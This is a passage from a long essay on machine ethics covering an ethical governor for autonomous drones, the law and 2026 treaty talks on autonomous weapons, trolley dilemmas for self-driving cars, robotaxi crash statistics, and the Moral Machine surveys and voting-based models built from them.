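In another test scenario, a simulated drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The planners have rated targets in the area at level 2. No prohibition rules out an attack as such, and the drone is obliged to engage convoys, so the governor searches for a way to attack. It rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then finds one that spares both and clears the bomb for release, although anyone in the taxi may die.

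The law on precautions is harder to satisfy than the table. In the prototype's invented statistics, a GBU-12 has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire has only a 20% chance, but its radius is 20 feet, so it would probably spare the taxi. If the missiles' chances are independent, firing all four would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander could reasonably argue over whether to give up 31 percentage points of success to protect the people in the taxi. The governor starts with the most destructive weapon and accepts the first one that passes, so it never compares the two plans.

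The simulations showed that a program can hold prohibitions from the law of war as explicit formulas, block a proposed attack that violates one, report the reason and search for a less harmful way to hit the target. Anyone with access to the table and constraints could predict what the governor would do with given inputs.

But the simulations left out nearly everything that makes targeting difficult. The drone had correct information about who was an enemy, where the buildings were and which vehicle was a taxi. Arkin and colleagues called accurate identification of targets a "major assumption" of the research and gave reasons for thinking that engineers would eventually achieve it. People had already rated the convoy's importance. One death counted as "low" collateral damage under the prototype's categories, and that boundary did not come from any legal source.

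Arkin called the first steps of the design "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusion of his earlier report, which the security writer Schneier reproduces in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. When the science writer Hyman asked whether the US military would use the architecture, Arkin said he didn't know, because researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in a project.

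### The numbers that armies already use

Armed forces were estimating civilian deaths long before anyone proposed automating the decision. American planners use a five-level procedure called collateral damage estimation. At the earlier levels, they check whether anything civilian lies within the weapon's hazard area and whether a different weapon, fuse or angle of attack would avoid it. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, roughly by multiplying the area affected by its population density and by the share of people likely to be hurt. In an invented example, a strike affects 2,000 square metres of housing with 0.02 people per square metre, and a quarter of them are likely to be hurt, so the estimate is ten casualties. If twice as many people are at home at night, the estimate is twenty.

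The method is known to leave out weapons that go astray and civilians who happen to be passing, so it might not have counted the people in Arkin's taxi.

Commanders have then used the estimate to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed permission from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Armies have set much lower thresholds in other campaigns, sometimes zero, depending on the politics of the war as well as the law.

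A threshold like 30 expected civilian deaths determines when a more senior person must decide, not when harm becomes excessive. A strike that would kill 29 civilians to hit one sentry would be unlawful despite falling below the threshold. One that would kill 31 to destroy a missile about to hit a city might be lawful. If engineers programmed a weapon to decide by the threshold alone, it would fire at the sentry and leave the missile alone. This would happen even if the casualty estimates were accurate and the software worked correctly, because the engineers would have used a rule about authority as a rule about proportionality.

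People can blur the difference even without software. Commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold in 2003, and Rumsfeld approved every one. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. An officer acting under that order still had to judge whether each target justified the deaths. But someone approving strike after strike under time pressure could easily come to treat 20 as an allowance and approve a strike just because the expected civilian deaths fell within it.

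A threshold for referring a decision to a higher authority is easy to program and quite defensible. A weapon could abort by itself whenever its estimate of civilian deaths exceeded a limit and ask for approval in all other cases, so that the only decision it could make alone would be to stop an attack.

### Objections and replies

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the best-known case against autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that proportionality depends on common sense, a grasp of the larger picture and an understanding of why people are behaving as they are, and he doubted that machines had any of these. He called on states to suspend the development of such weapons until they had agreed on rules. The ICRC similarly holds that assessing a person's status takes qualitative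 judgement that cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile. Some philosophers go further and deny that any set of rules could capture moral judgement, or that a machine could ever kill for the right reasons.

Two claims are mixed together here, and the first is that machines can't interpret what is going on. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it to shoot can look alike to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some people take it to mean only a wish to talk. This is a strong objection to a weapon that matches shapes against a stored profile. It is weaker against newer AI models, which can describe in some detail what people in a video are doing. But they can't do this reliably enough for a decision to kill, or when an enemy is trying to fool them.

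The other claim is about the comparison itself, and better perception doesn't answer it. Even if a drone knew exactly who was in the taxi, someone would still have to decide whether destroying the convoy justified killing them. A human commander has no table of values for this either, but can be asked to justify the decision and can notice when a case differs from those the planners considered.

Neither claim rules out every autonomous weapon. For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, usually far from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. People make the proportionality judgement when they choose where and when to switch such a gun on. The ICRC wants a treaty to set similar limits on what autonomous weapons can target, and on where and for how long they can be used. Under those limits, nobody would have to encode an exchange rate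 between civilian deaths and military gain, because civilians would rarely be at risk.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different worry in the 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, arguing that we can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it learns or chooses later. The officer who sent it out did not choose those victims and could not have predicted the attack. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer. If nobody can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concluded, using the weapon is wrong. This problem is now known as the responsibility gap.

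One reply is that officers already answer for weapons they do not fully control. An artillery commander can't predict where every shell will land, but is still to blame for firing near a village without good reason. The ICRC similarly says that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and remains accountable for the lawfulness of that decision. Arkin's architecture includes a "responsibility advisor" for this purpose, and the governor's algorithm permits an attack only after someone has assumed responsibility for it.

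Sparrow could reply that making someone press a button marked "I accept responsibility" doesn't by itself make it fair to blame them. Assigning responsibility this way works best where the officer could understand what the weapon was likely to do. With the governor, an investigator could trace the taxi passenger's death to the level 2 rating, or to whoever defined one death as low. With a neural network whose behaviour nobody can explain, it is much harder to find someone who can fairly be blamed. The ICRC treats such a weapon as unlawful. If its user can't predict or explain what it will hit, activating it amounts to firing blind. The officer is then responsible for having used it, whatever it goes on to do.

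Arkin's main argument for building the governor was that human soldiers often behave badly. A 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq found that fewer than half thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating them. A robot would not take revenge for a dead friend. It would not need to protect itself either, so it could wait to be certain before shooting, while a frightened soldier might not. Arkin claimed only that a machine might break the law less often than people do. Heyns agreed that robots would not act out of panic or hatred, but pointed out that they also could not show mercy.

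The argument is a good reason not to compare machines with an ideal soldier, but a weaker reason to let them decide. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger and able to wait, so some of the benefit comes from distance rather than autonomy. Surveys of misconduct also provide little evidence of how often a machine would misidentify people, which is the error that matters most for a robot without malice. And an army could use the governor to block attacks its soldiers should not make, while leaving the remaining decisions to them. Arkin also had something like this in mind. He told Hyman that sending a message to military lawyers for later review would "hopefully" discourage soldiers from illegal attacks.

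### How the weapon's problem differs from the car's

Engineers can judge a car by how rarely it hurts anyone, but they cannot judge most weapons that way, because most weapons are meant to do harm. The trade-off between hitting a target and sparing the people near it can therefore arise in any ordinary attack, while a car faces such a choice only when something has gone wrong. Like the doctrine of double effect, the law treats deaths that an attacker intends differently from deaths that the attacker only foresees. This distinction matters less for a car's program, which is not supposed to target anyone.

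A weapon also has an opponent who can exploit its settings. If the enemy learns that a drone will accept one civilian death but not five, it can park its convoys at bus stops. Using civilians as shields is a war crime, but the attacker still has a duty to protect them. The enemy can also deceive the sensors, for example by making a truck resemble an ambulance or by sending false signals. The ICRC lists such deception among the things a user must understand before activating a weapon. Pedestrians might learn to exploit cautious cars by stepping out in front of them, but hardly anyone would do it to cause a crash.

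A carmaker can publish its car's criterion with little loss of safety, which lets passengers and voters argue about it, but if an army published a weapon's criterion, the enemy would learn how to defeat the weapon. The army could show the rule to lawyers and inspectors in secret, which would satisfy the requirement that someone can state it beforehand, but the civilians living under the drone would never learn how the rule weighs their lives.

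In other respects the weapon's task is easier. The car at the crossing cannot avoid endangering someone, but a drone looking for convoys can usually fly home. Most attacks are therefore not dilemmas in the strict sense, and "if in doubt, don't fire" is a usable rule for a weapon. Holding fire can also cause harm, since the convoy may go on to shell a town, but it gives a person time to look again.

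Defensive weapons are the exception, because a weapon like the hospital gun has only seconds to act and can't safely hold its fire. The ICRC's proposed limits would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. Read literally, they would bar the gun from firing on its own over a busy street, which would protect the passers-by but leave the patients dependent on an alert human operator. The rule may still be right overall, since few guns guard hospitals and many armies would want to call their weapons defensive to qualify for an exemption.

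### The rules in late 2026

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against a target. Senior officials must review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

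The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

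International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. The UN (2025) records that a group of government experts had a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its form. The group's July 2026 draft covered human control in some detail but did not specify how many civilian deaths a target could justify. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft's requirement for human judgement and control, and its ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. That restriction would have excluded a bus, which may carry troops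 in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, when a weapon activated at noon could still strike it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. At that point, treaty supporters hoped that the convention's review conference in Geneva, starting on 16 November, would open formal negotiations.

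The UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the word had become "elaborate" and the latter had been removed. Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives a drier account of the same result. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss hosts called the compromise a significant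 step forward, and the ICRC regretted it.

The expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument, but under the consensus rule any one of the 128 states can block it.

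## Do real vehicles face these choices, and does it matter if they do not?

Several critics think cars will almost never face choices like those in trolley cases, and that discussing such cases distracts people from more important questions about cars.

### Too slow to need the choice, too fast to make it

In Johannes Himmelreich's version of the argument, which Keeling reports, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can usually just stop, and one going too fast to stop probably can't steer precisely enough to decide who gets hurt.

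A rough calculation supports this for city streets. Suppose the tyres can slow or turn the car at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road. At 50 km/h the car needs about 14 metres to stop and about 10.5 metres to move two metres sideways. For just over three metres, which it covers in a quarter of a second, it can still swerve but can no longer stop. A dilemma arises only if someone steps out while the car is in that stretch and someone else is standing where it would swerve. Even if the car starts braking only 10.5 metres away, it hits at about 24 km/h, while a car that only swerves arrives at nearly full speed. Below about 38 km/h the stretch disappears because the car needs less distance to stop than to swerve.

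The same calculation supports Himmelreich much less on a fast road. At 108 km/h the car needs 64 metres to stop but only 23 to move sideways, and if it starts braking 23 metres away, it still hits at about 87 km/h. It therefore has well over a second in which it could steer but not stop. There is still a choice to make in that time, although the outcome is uncertain because a car at the limit of its tyres has no grip left for corrections and might not steer accurately.

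The philosopher Patrick Lin describes a case in which speed isn't the problem. An automated car is stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a truck behind is not going to stop. If the car stays where it is, its passenger will probably get whiplash. If it darts to the right, the truck will hit the children. Staying is obviously right when the passenger risks only whiplash, but less obviously so if the truck is heavy enough to kill the passenger. This case and Goodall's bus on the bridge show that dilemmas are possible, but not whether they are common.

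### Roff's objection

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that trolley cases misdescribe how a car decides. Roff expects automated cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for making decisions with incomplete information. A car's information is incomplete because parked vans hide people, sensors have a limited range, and the scene changes while the computer processes the readings. The program therefore keeps a "belief", which is a set of possible situations with a probability for each, and updates it after every observation.

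Suppose the program gives a 10% chance that a woman at the kerb will step out. She leans forward, as 60% of people do when they are about to step out and 10% do when they aren't. The probability rises to 40% (0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.09)). A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Roff compares this to being tired with a paper to finish. A nap gives some sleep at once, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early gives more sleep overall. Slowing down while the woman is still on the kerb delays the car by a second or two but lets it stop if she steps out.

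Roff's car makes a long series of choices with uncertain results, rather than the single choice with known results found in a trolley case. Roff adds that a learning system might need thousands of simulated trolley cases before it could handle one, and that engineers would first have to specify the right answers, which philosophers have never agreed on. Even this training would not guarantee that the system could handle a real dilemma, because a real dilemma is always an outlier.

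This explains well why a well-designed car should meet few dilemmas, although, as Roff acknowledges, real planners only approximate the model because exact solutions take too long to compute. But a car that has made a series of sensible choices can still meet a bus in the wrong lane. Every action then has a low expected reward, and the policy still picks one, based on the penalties that engineers set for hitting different things. Roff remarks that the mathematics can't help until somebody specifies what is right, which seems to me a reason to think about dilemmas rather than set them aside.

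Roff would rather examine how engineers set rewards for cars' everyday behaviour and ask who benefits from the technology. For example, delivery cars may improve service for affluent shoppers without helping poor neighbourhoods that lack a supermarket.

### What the crash records show

David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further than Roff. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that Twohig called the dilemma a myth, arguing that an automated car could not, in theory, face an accident it can't prevent. The French motoring site adds "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"), and the doubt is fair. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025 when a speeding driver hit it and other waiting cars, killing someone in another car, and no software in the Waymo could have prevented the crash.

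Still, robotaxis have a far better safety record than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance on comparable streets. Waymo calculated these figures itself from crash reports that it has to file with the federal government. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by an American insurers' research institute, which covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In San Francisco, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%.

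The Waymo figures put a rough upper limit on how common dilemmas can be. If every option seriously harms someone, a dilemma should end in a serious crash, so there can have been at most about three dilemmas, or one per 90 million miles. But the figures could miss some dilemmas. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so if a Waymo braked and let Keeling's motorcyclist slide into the crowd, its total would not include the deaths. And a choice between two 30% risks of death will often end with everyone alive.

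A rate of one per 90 million miles is also not obviously low. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. There would be about 12,000 dilemmas a year if just one of Waymo's three serious crashes was a dilemma and every car in the country met them at that rate. Even if none of the three was, 271 million miles is too few to rule out a similar number. The mileage also comes from an easier setting. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data travelled only on mapped urban roads, while the gap between being able to steer and being able to stop is widest on fast roads.

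The best-known crashes of automated cars were not dilemmas. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. By Waymo's account, the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6. In the first two cases the software got the situation wrong, and in the third the car braked, as almost anyone would want it to.

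Less famous crashes could have involved dilemmas that no one noticed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sorts crashes into eleven types, and Waymo's site uses similar groups, such as head-on crashes and crashes with cyclists. These categories describe the impact but not what else the car could have done. An investigator looking for a dilemma would need the car's log of the paths it rejected and the car's estimate of who was on each.

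Stopping can also cause harm that no crash database includes. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and sent confirmation requests to remote staff faster than the staff could answer them. Nobody was hurt, but in July 2026 federal regulators warned of a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. A patient may die because a stopped car delayed an ambulance. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) wants manufacturers to identify conflicts like this in advance and demonstrate what their cars will do. That request is reasonable even if cars rarely have to choose whom to hit.

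### Can imaginary cases still help?

Keeling thinks trolley cases would matter even if no car ever met one. The argument that they are irrelevant because they won't happen needs the premise that a type of case can bear on a car's design only if cars will encounter it. Keeling compares this premise to dismissing the ideal gas law because no ideal gas exists. The law relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide, but it predicts fairly well how real gases behave. A trolley case likewise leaves out nearly every detail of a situation so that we can see whether one property, such as killing someone instead of letting them die, makes a moral difference.

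The comparison makes ethics look somewhat more testable than it is. Chemists can measure a real gas to find the error in the ideal gas law. For air in an ordinary room the error is far below 1%, but at very high pressure it is large enough that they use other equations. Nobody can measure the right answer on the bridge to check the verdict in a trolley case against it.

Keeling replies that we should expect a property to matter on the road as it does in the imagined case, unless we have good reason to think the two cases are radically different. But in 1988 the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that moral factors may interact, and called the assumption that they simply add up "the additive fallacy". Killing might be much worse than letting die when the victim is standing on the pavement, but hardly worse when the victim caused the emergency. A designer who learned from one pair of cases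 how much worse killing is could easily apply that difference to cases where it doesn't hold.

Imaginary cases work better as counterexamples. The skidding motorcyclist casts doubt on the idea that only harm matters, whether or not such a skid ever happens. Keeling is slightly unfair to De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez here, since they called avoiding harm the "main" safety goal, not the only one. They also wrote that the improvements we expect from automated cars are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". Keeling agrees, but compares that criticism to faulting a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

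### Is risk a different kind of problem?

Another objection is that trolley cases leave out things that matter in real crashes, such as who caused the danger and whether a manufacturer owes its passengers special protection. Keeling answers that these extra factors don't make the factors in trolley cases irrelevant. That is true, but if Kagan is right, the extra factors may change how much the others count.

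Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids write that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". In a trolley case five people will die, but on the road each of the five has only some chance of dying, which is different from suffering a small amount of harm.

Keeling replies that trolley cases are only meant to help choose u, the values in the expected-utility formula, and that a program needs u whether or not the outcomes are certain. In the crossing example, the engineers who assigned −2 to a death caused by steering into someone made a moral judgement that did not depend on how likely the death was.

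This works for anything that can be a weight, but it works badly for absolute prohibitions, which many people take from the footbridge case. A rule that a car must never kill an uninvolved person to save others is clear when the results are certain. On the road, though, nearly every swerve has some chance of killing someone uninvolved, so if the rule forbids any chance at all, the car can hardly ever swerve. If it forbids only chances above a threshold, such as one in a thousand, somebody has to choose the threshold, and trolley cases can't help because every probability in them is zero or one.

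A threshold also gives odd results when cars repeat a manoeuvre. A swerve with a 0.0008 chance of killing a bystander is below the limit, but a fleet that makes it a million times will kill about 800 people. Nyholm and Smids therefore seem right about prohibitions, even if Keeling is right about weights.

### Small risks over millions of trips

A car spreads risk among people whenever it drives, even when no crash is imminent. Driving faster saves the passenger time but makes any collision with a pedestrian worse. A short following distance endangers the people in both cars, while a long one invites other drivers to cut in. Moving left in the lane gives a cyclist more room but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Jean-François Bonnefon and other researchers have called this the statistical version of the trolley problem. Uber's one-second delay made a trade-off of this kind, reducing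 false alarms but putting anyone in the road at greater risk. Planners such as the Munich one already calculate such risks for each path.

Suppose a fleet of vehicles drives ten billion miles a year. At the 2024 American rate, human driving over that distance would result in about 119 deaths. The fleet passes a cyclist every twenty miles, or 500 million times a year, and its engineers have to choose how the vehicles pass.

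| Setting | Cyclists killed per year | People in cars killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap of 1 metre | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Leave a gap of 1.5 metres | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Leave a gap of 2 metres | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Wait until the opposite lane is clear | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Even with the narrowest gap, a cyclist's risk of dying in any one pass is about one in 62 million. No car in the fleet faces a dilemma, and almost every pass ends with nobody hurt. Yet if the engineers change the gap from 1 metre to 1.5, five fewer cyclists and two more people in cars will die each year. Of the three gaps, the narrowest is best for people in cars, the widest is best for cyclists, and the middle one kills the fewest people. The criteria favour different options, as they did at the crossing, but here nobody will be able to identify the cyclists the change saved.

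Waiting kills fewer people than any of the gaps, but it delays passengers, a harm that trolley cases never include. If waiting adds twenty seconds to each pass, the fleet's passengers will lose about 2.8 million hours a year. That is roughly a century of waiting for each life saved compared with the 1.5-metre gap.

The statistical choice is also easier to defend morally than the choice in a trolley case. The workman on the side track gains nothing when the trolley turns, but many cyclists also travel by car, and a setting that makes cycling riskier for them can reduce their risk in a car by more. People who cycle but never travel by car don't get this benefit, so it can't justify every setting.

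Waymo's injury figures suggest that the share of harm borne by each group of road users can change even as each group becomes safer. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians, 65 with cyclists and 43 with motorcyclists. Waymo had 7, 9 and 8. Pedestrians' share of the crashes in these three groups fell from 46% to 29%, while motorcyclists' share rose from 21% to 33%. With so few crashes, some of the shift may be chance, and we can't tell from these figures whether any software setting caused it.

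### What experts say about everyday driving

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists, twelve from universities and six from industry, what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They also showed the specialists a video of an ordinary conflict, in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist going half as fast. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

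The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into thirteen categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and emissions. In the cyclist case, the experts consistently put safety first and would let the car break a traffic rule if obeying it would defeat something more important. One pointed out that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. Several treated obeying the law as a moral baseline, but another thought a car should not keep to the speed limit when doing so would be more dangerous. That expert still wanted cars to follow the rules at roundabouts where local drivers ignore them.

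Suryana and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and some of the categories rest on a single expert's remarks, so the list is better evidence of what a designer might overlook than of how much each reason should count. The experts' agreement on safety is also more limited than it seems, because they did not have to say whose safety comes first when the car can't protect everyone equally. Under fairness, the researchers list both equal treatment of all road users and protection for vulnerable ones. For the fleet passing cyclists, counting every death equally favours a gap of 1.5 metres, while giving priority to vulnerable road users favours 2 metres.

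## Should the public or the passenger choose the criterion?

If specialists do not settle whose safety comes first, the people who will ride in automated cars or cross the road in front of them could vote on one criterion for every car. Alternatively, each passenger could choose a setting for their own car.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked what people think of cars that sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. They ran six online surveys of US residents, paying each participant 25 cents, and published the results in *Science* in 2016. The scores out of 100 are medians, except in survey 5.

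| Survey | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved if the sacrifice saved one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a relative in the car, people rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimises casualties at 19, and one that protects its passengers at 50 |
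| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | People rated their likelihood of buying at 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties, and at 59 if it didn't |

The people in survey 3 still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality when they imagined a relative in the car, but they didn't want to buy a car that would make it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everybody gains if other people's cars minimise casualties but is tempted to make an exception for their own.

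A law could remove the temptation, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that it might cause more deaths than it prevents by putting people off automated cars. Suppose these cars would halve American road deaths, which were 39,254 in 2024, and that a compulsory sacrifice rule would save a further 500 people a year. If the rule delayed the switch to automated cars by one year, about 19,600 more people would die, and the rule would take about 39 years to save that many. If it saved 5,000 people a year, it would take about four years. Whether the warning is right therefore depends on how common these dilemmas are, which nobody knows.

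It also depends on how well people in 2015 could predict what they would buy. Hardly any of them had ridden in an automated car, and even the car that protected its passengers scored only 50. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in survey 6 might not last. Most people who ride in driverless cars today hire them for a single trip, and they probably think more about the price and the wait than about whom the car would hit.

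### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers then worked with a larger team on a website called the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part.

Visitors saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

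A session had 13 scenarios. As Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, two scenarios tested each of six contrasts: people against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high social status against low. The thirteenth was random. The software also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With 18 versions of each of the 1.4 million combinations of characters, there were about 26 million possible scenarios. No ordinary survey could cover that many, but random sampling let the researchers estimate each factor's effect separately.

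They measured each preference as a difference in the probability of survival. Young characters, for instance, were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so people spared the young about three times out of four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless, though less strongly, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

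Nearly half a million participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example. Choices differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

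The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with large income gaps favoured high-status characters more. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, so they might be more willing than others to let the car at the crossing hit the three people walking against the light.

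These results are good evidence about the people who played, but those people chose to take part. Awad and colleagues think their sample resembles the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars, and warn governments not to treat it as definitive evidence of what a society wants. The scenarios also made every death certain and every character recognisable, so players never had to judge whether a 30% risk to three pedestrians is worse than a 50% risk to one passenger.

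### When people can refuse to choose

The Moral Machine website did not let users answer that the car should ignore whether the victims were men or women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this omission created the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They ran several studies that offered equal treatment as a third answer, and people overwhelmingly chose it. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, they also pointed out that the Moral Machine's conclusion contradicts a preference for equal treatment enshrined in the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

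A forced choice can mislead. Suppose 80% of people think the victims' sex is irrelevant and click at random, while the other 20% always spare the woman. Women then survive in 60% of the choices and men in 40%, and this 20-point gap looks like a public preference even though four people in five don't have one. The result for age can't be explained away like this, because a 49-point gap would require at least 49% of people to favour the young consistently, even if everyone else clicked at random.

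The Moral Machine team replied that the wording of the new answer partly explained why people chose it. Someone might agree that a car should "treat young and old equally" but hesitate to say it should "ignore whether it is about to kill a child". Bigman and Gray's second study used a less flattering wording than their first, and on half of its questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. The Moral Machine team also pointed to a part of its website where people could set a slider for each preference after their 13 decisions. That seems fairer, since people can leave a slider in the middle without endorsing an attractive phrase.

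Both sides are probably right about each other's method. The Moral Machine exaggerated how many people want cars to discriminate, and the new answer made equality sound as if it had no drawbacks. Someone who picks that answer also hasn't said what the car should do, because it still has to hit somebody. In 2025 Bigman, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair proposed asking about impartiality instead, but their case of the mother and child showed that this doesn't settle whom the car should hit either.

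### Turning votes into a program

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built software that turns Moral Machine answers into choices for a car. They note that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the right principles, and propose using an approximation that society can agree on.

They began by collecting votes. Their data contain 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

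The software then learns a model of each voter. It describes an outcome by a list x of 23 numbers, which record, among other things, how many of each character die, whether they are passengers and whether they were crossing legally. Each voter has a list β of 23 weights, and the voter's score for an outcome, β·x, is the sum of each number times its weight. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

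P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability using the bell curve. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of one gives 84%. The software picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

Next it averages all the voters' weights into a single list. The engineers do this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models.

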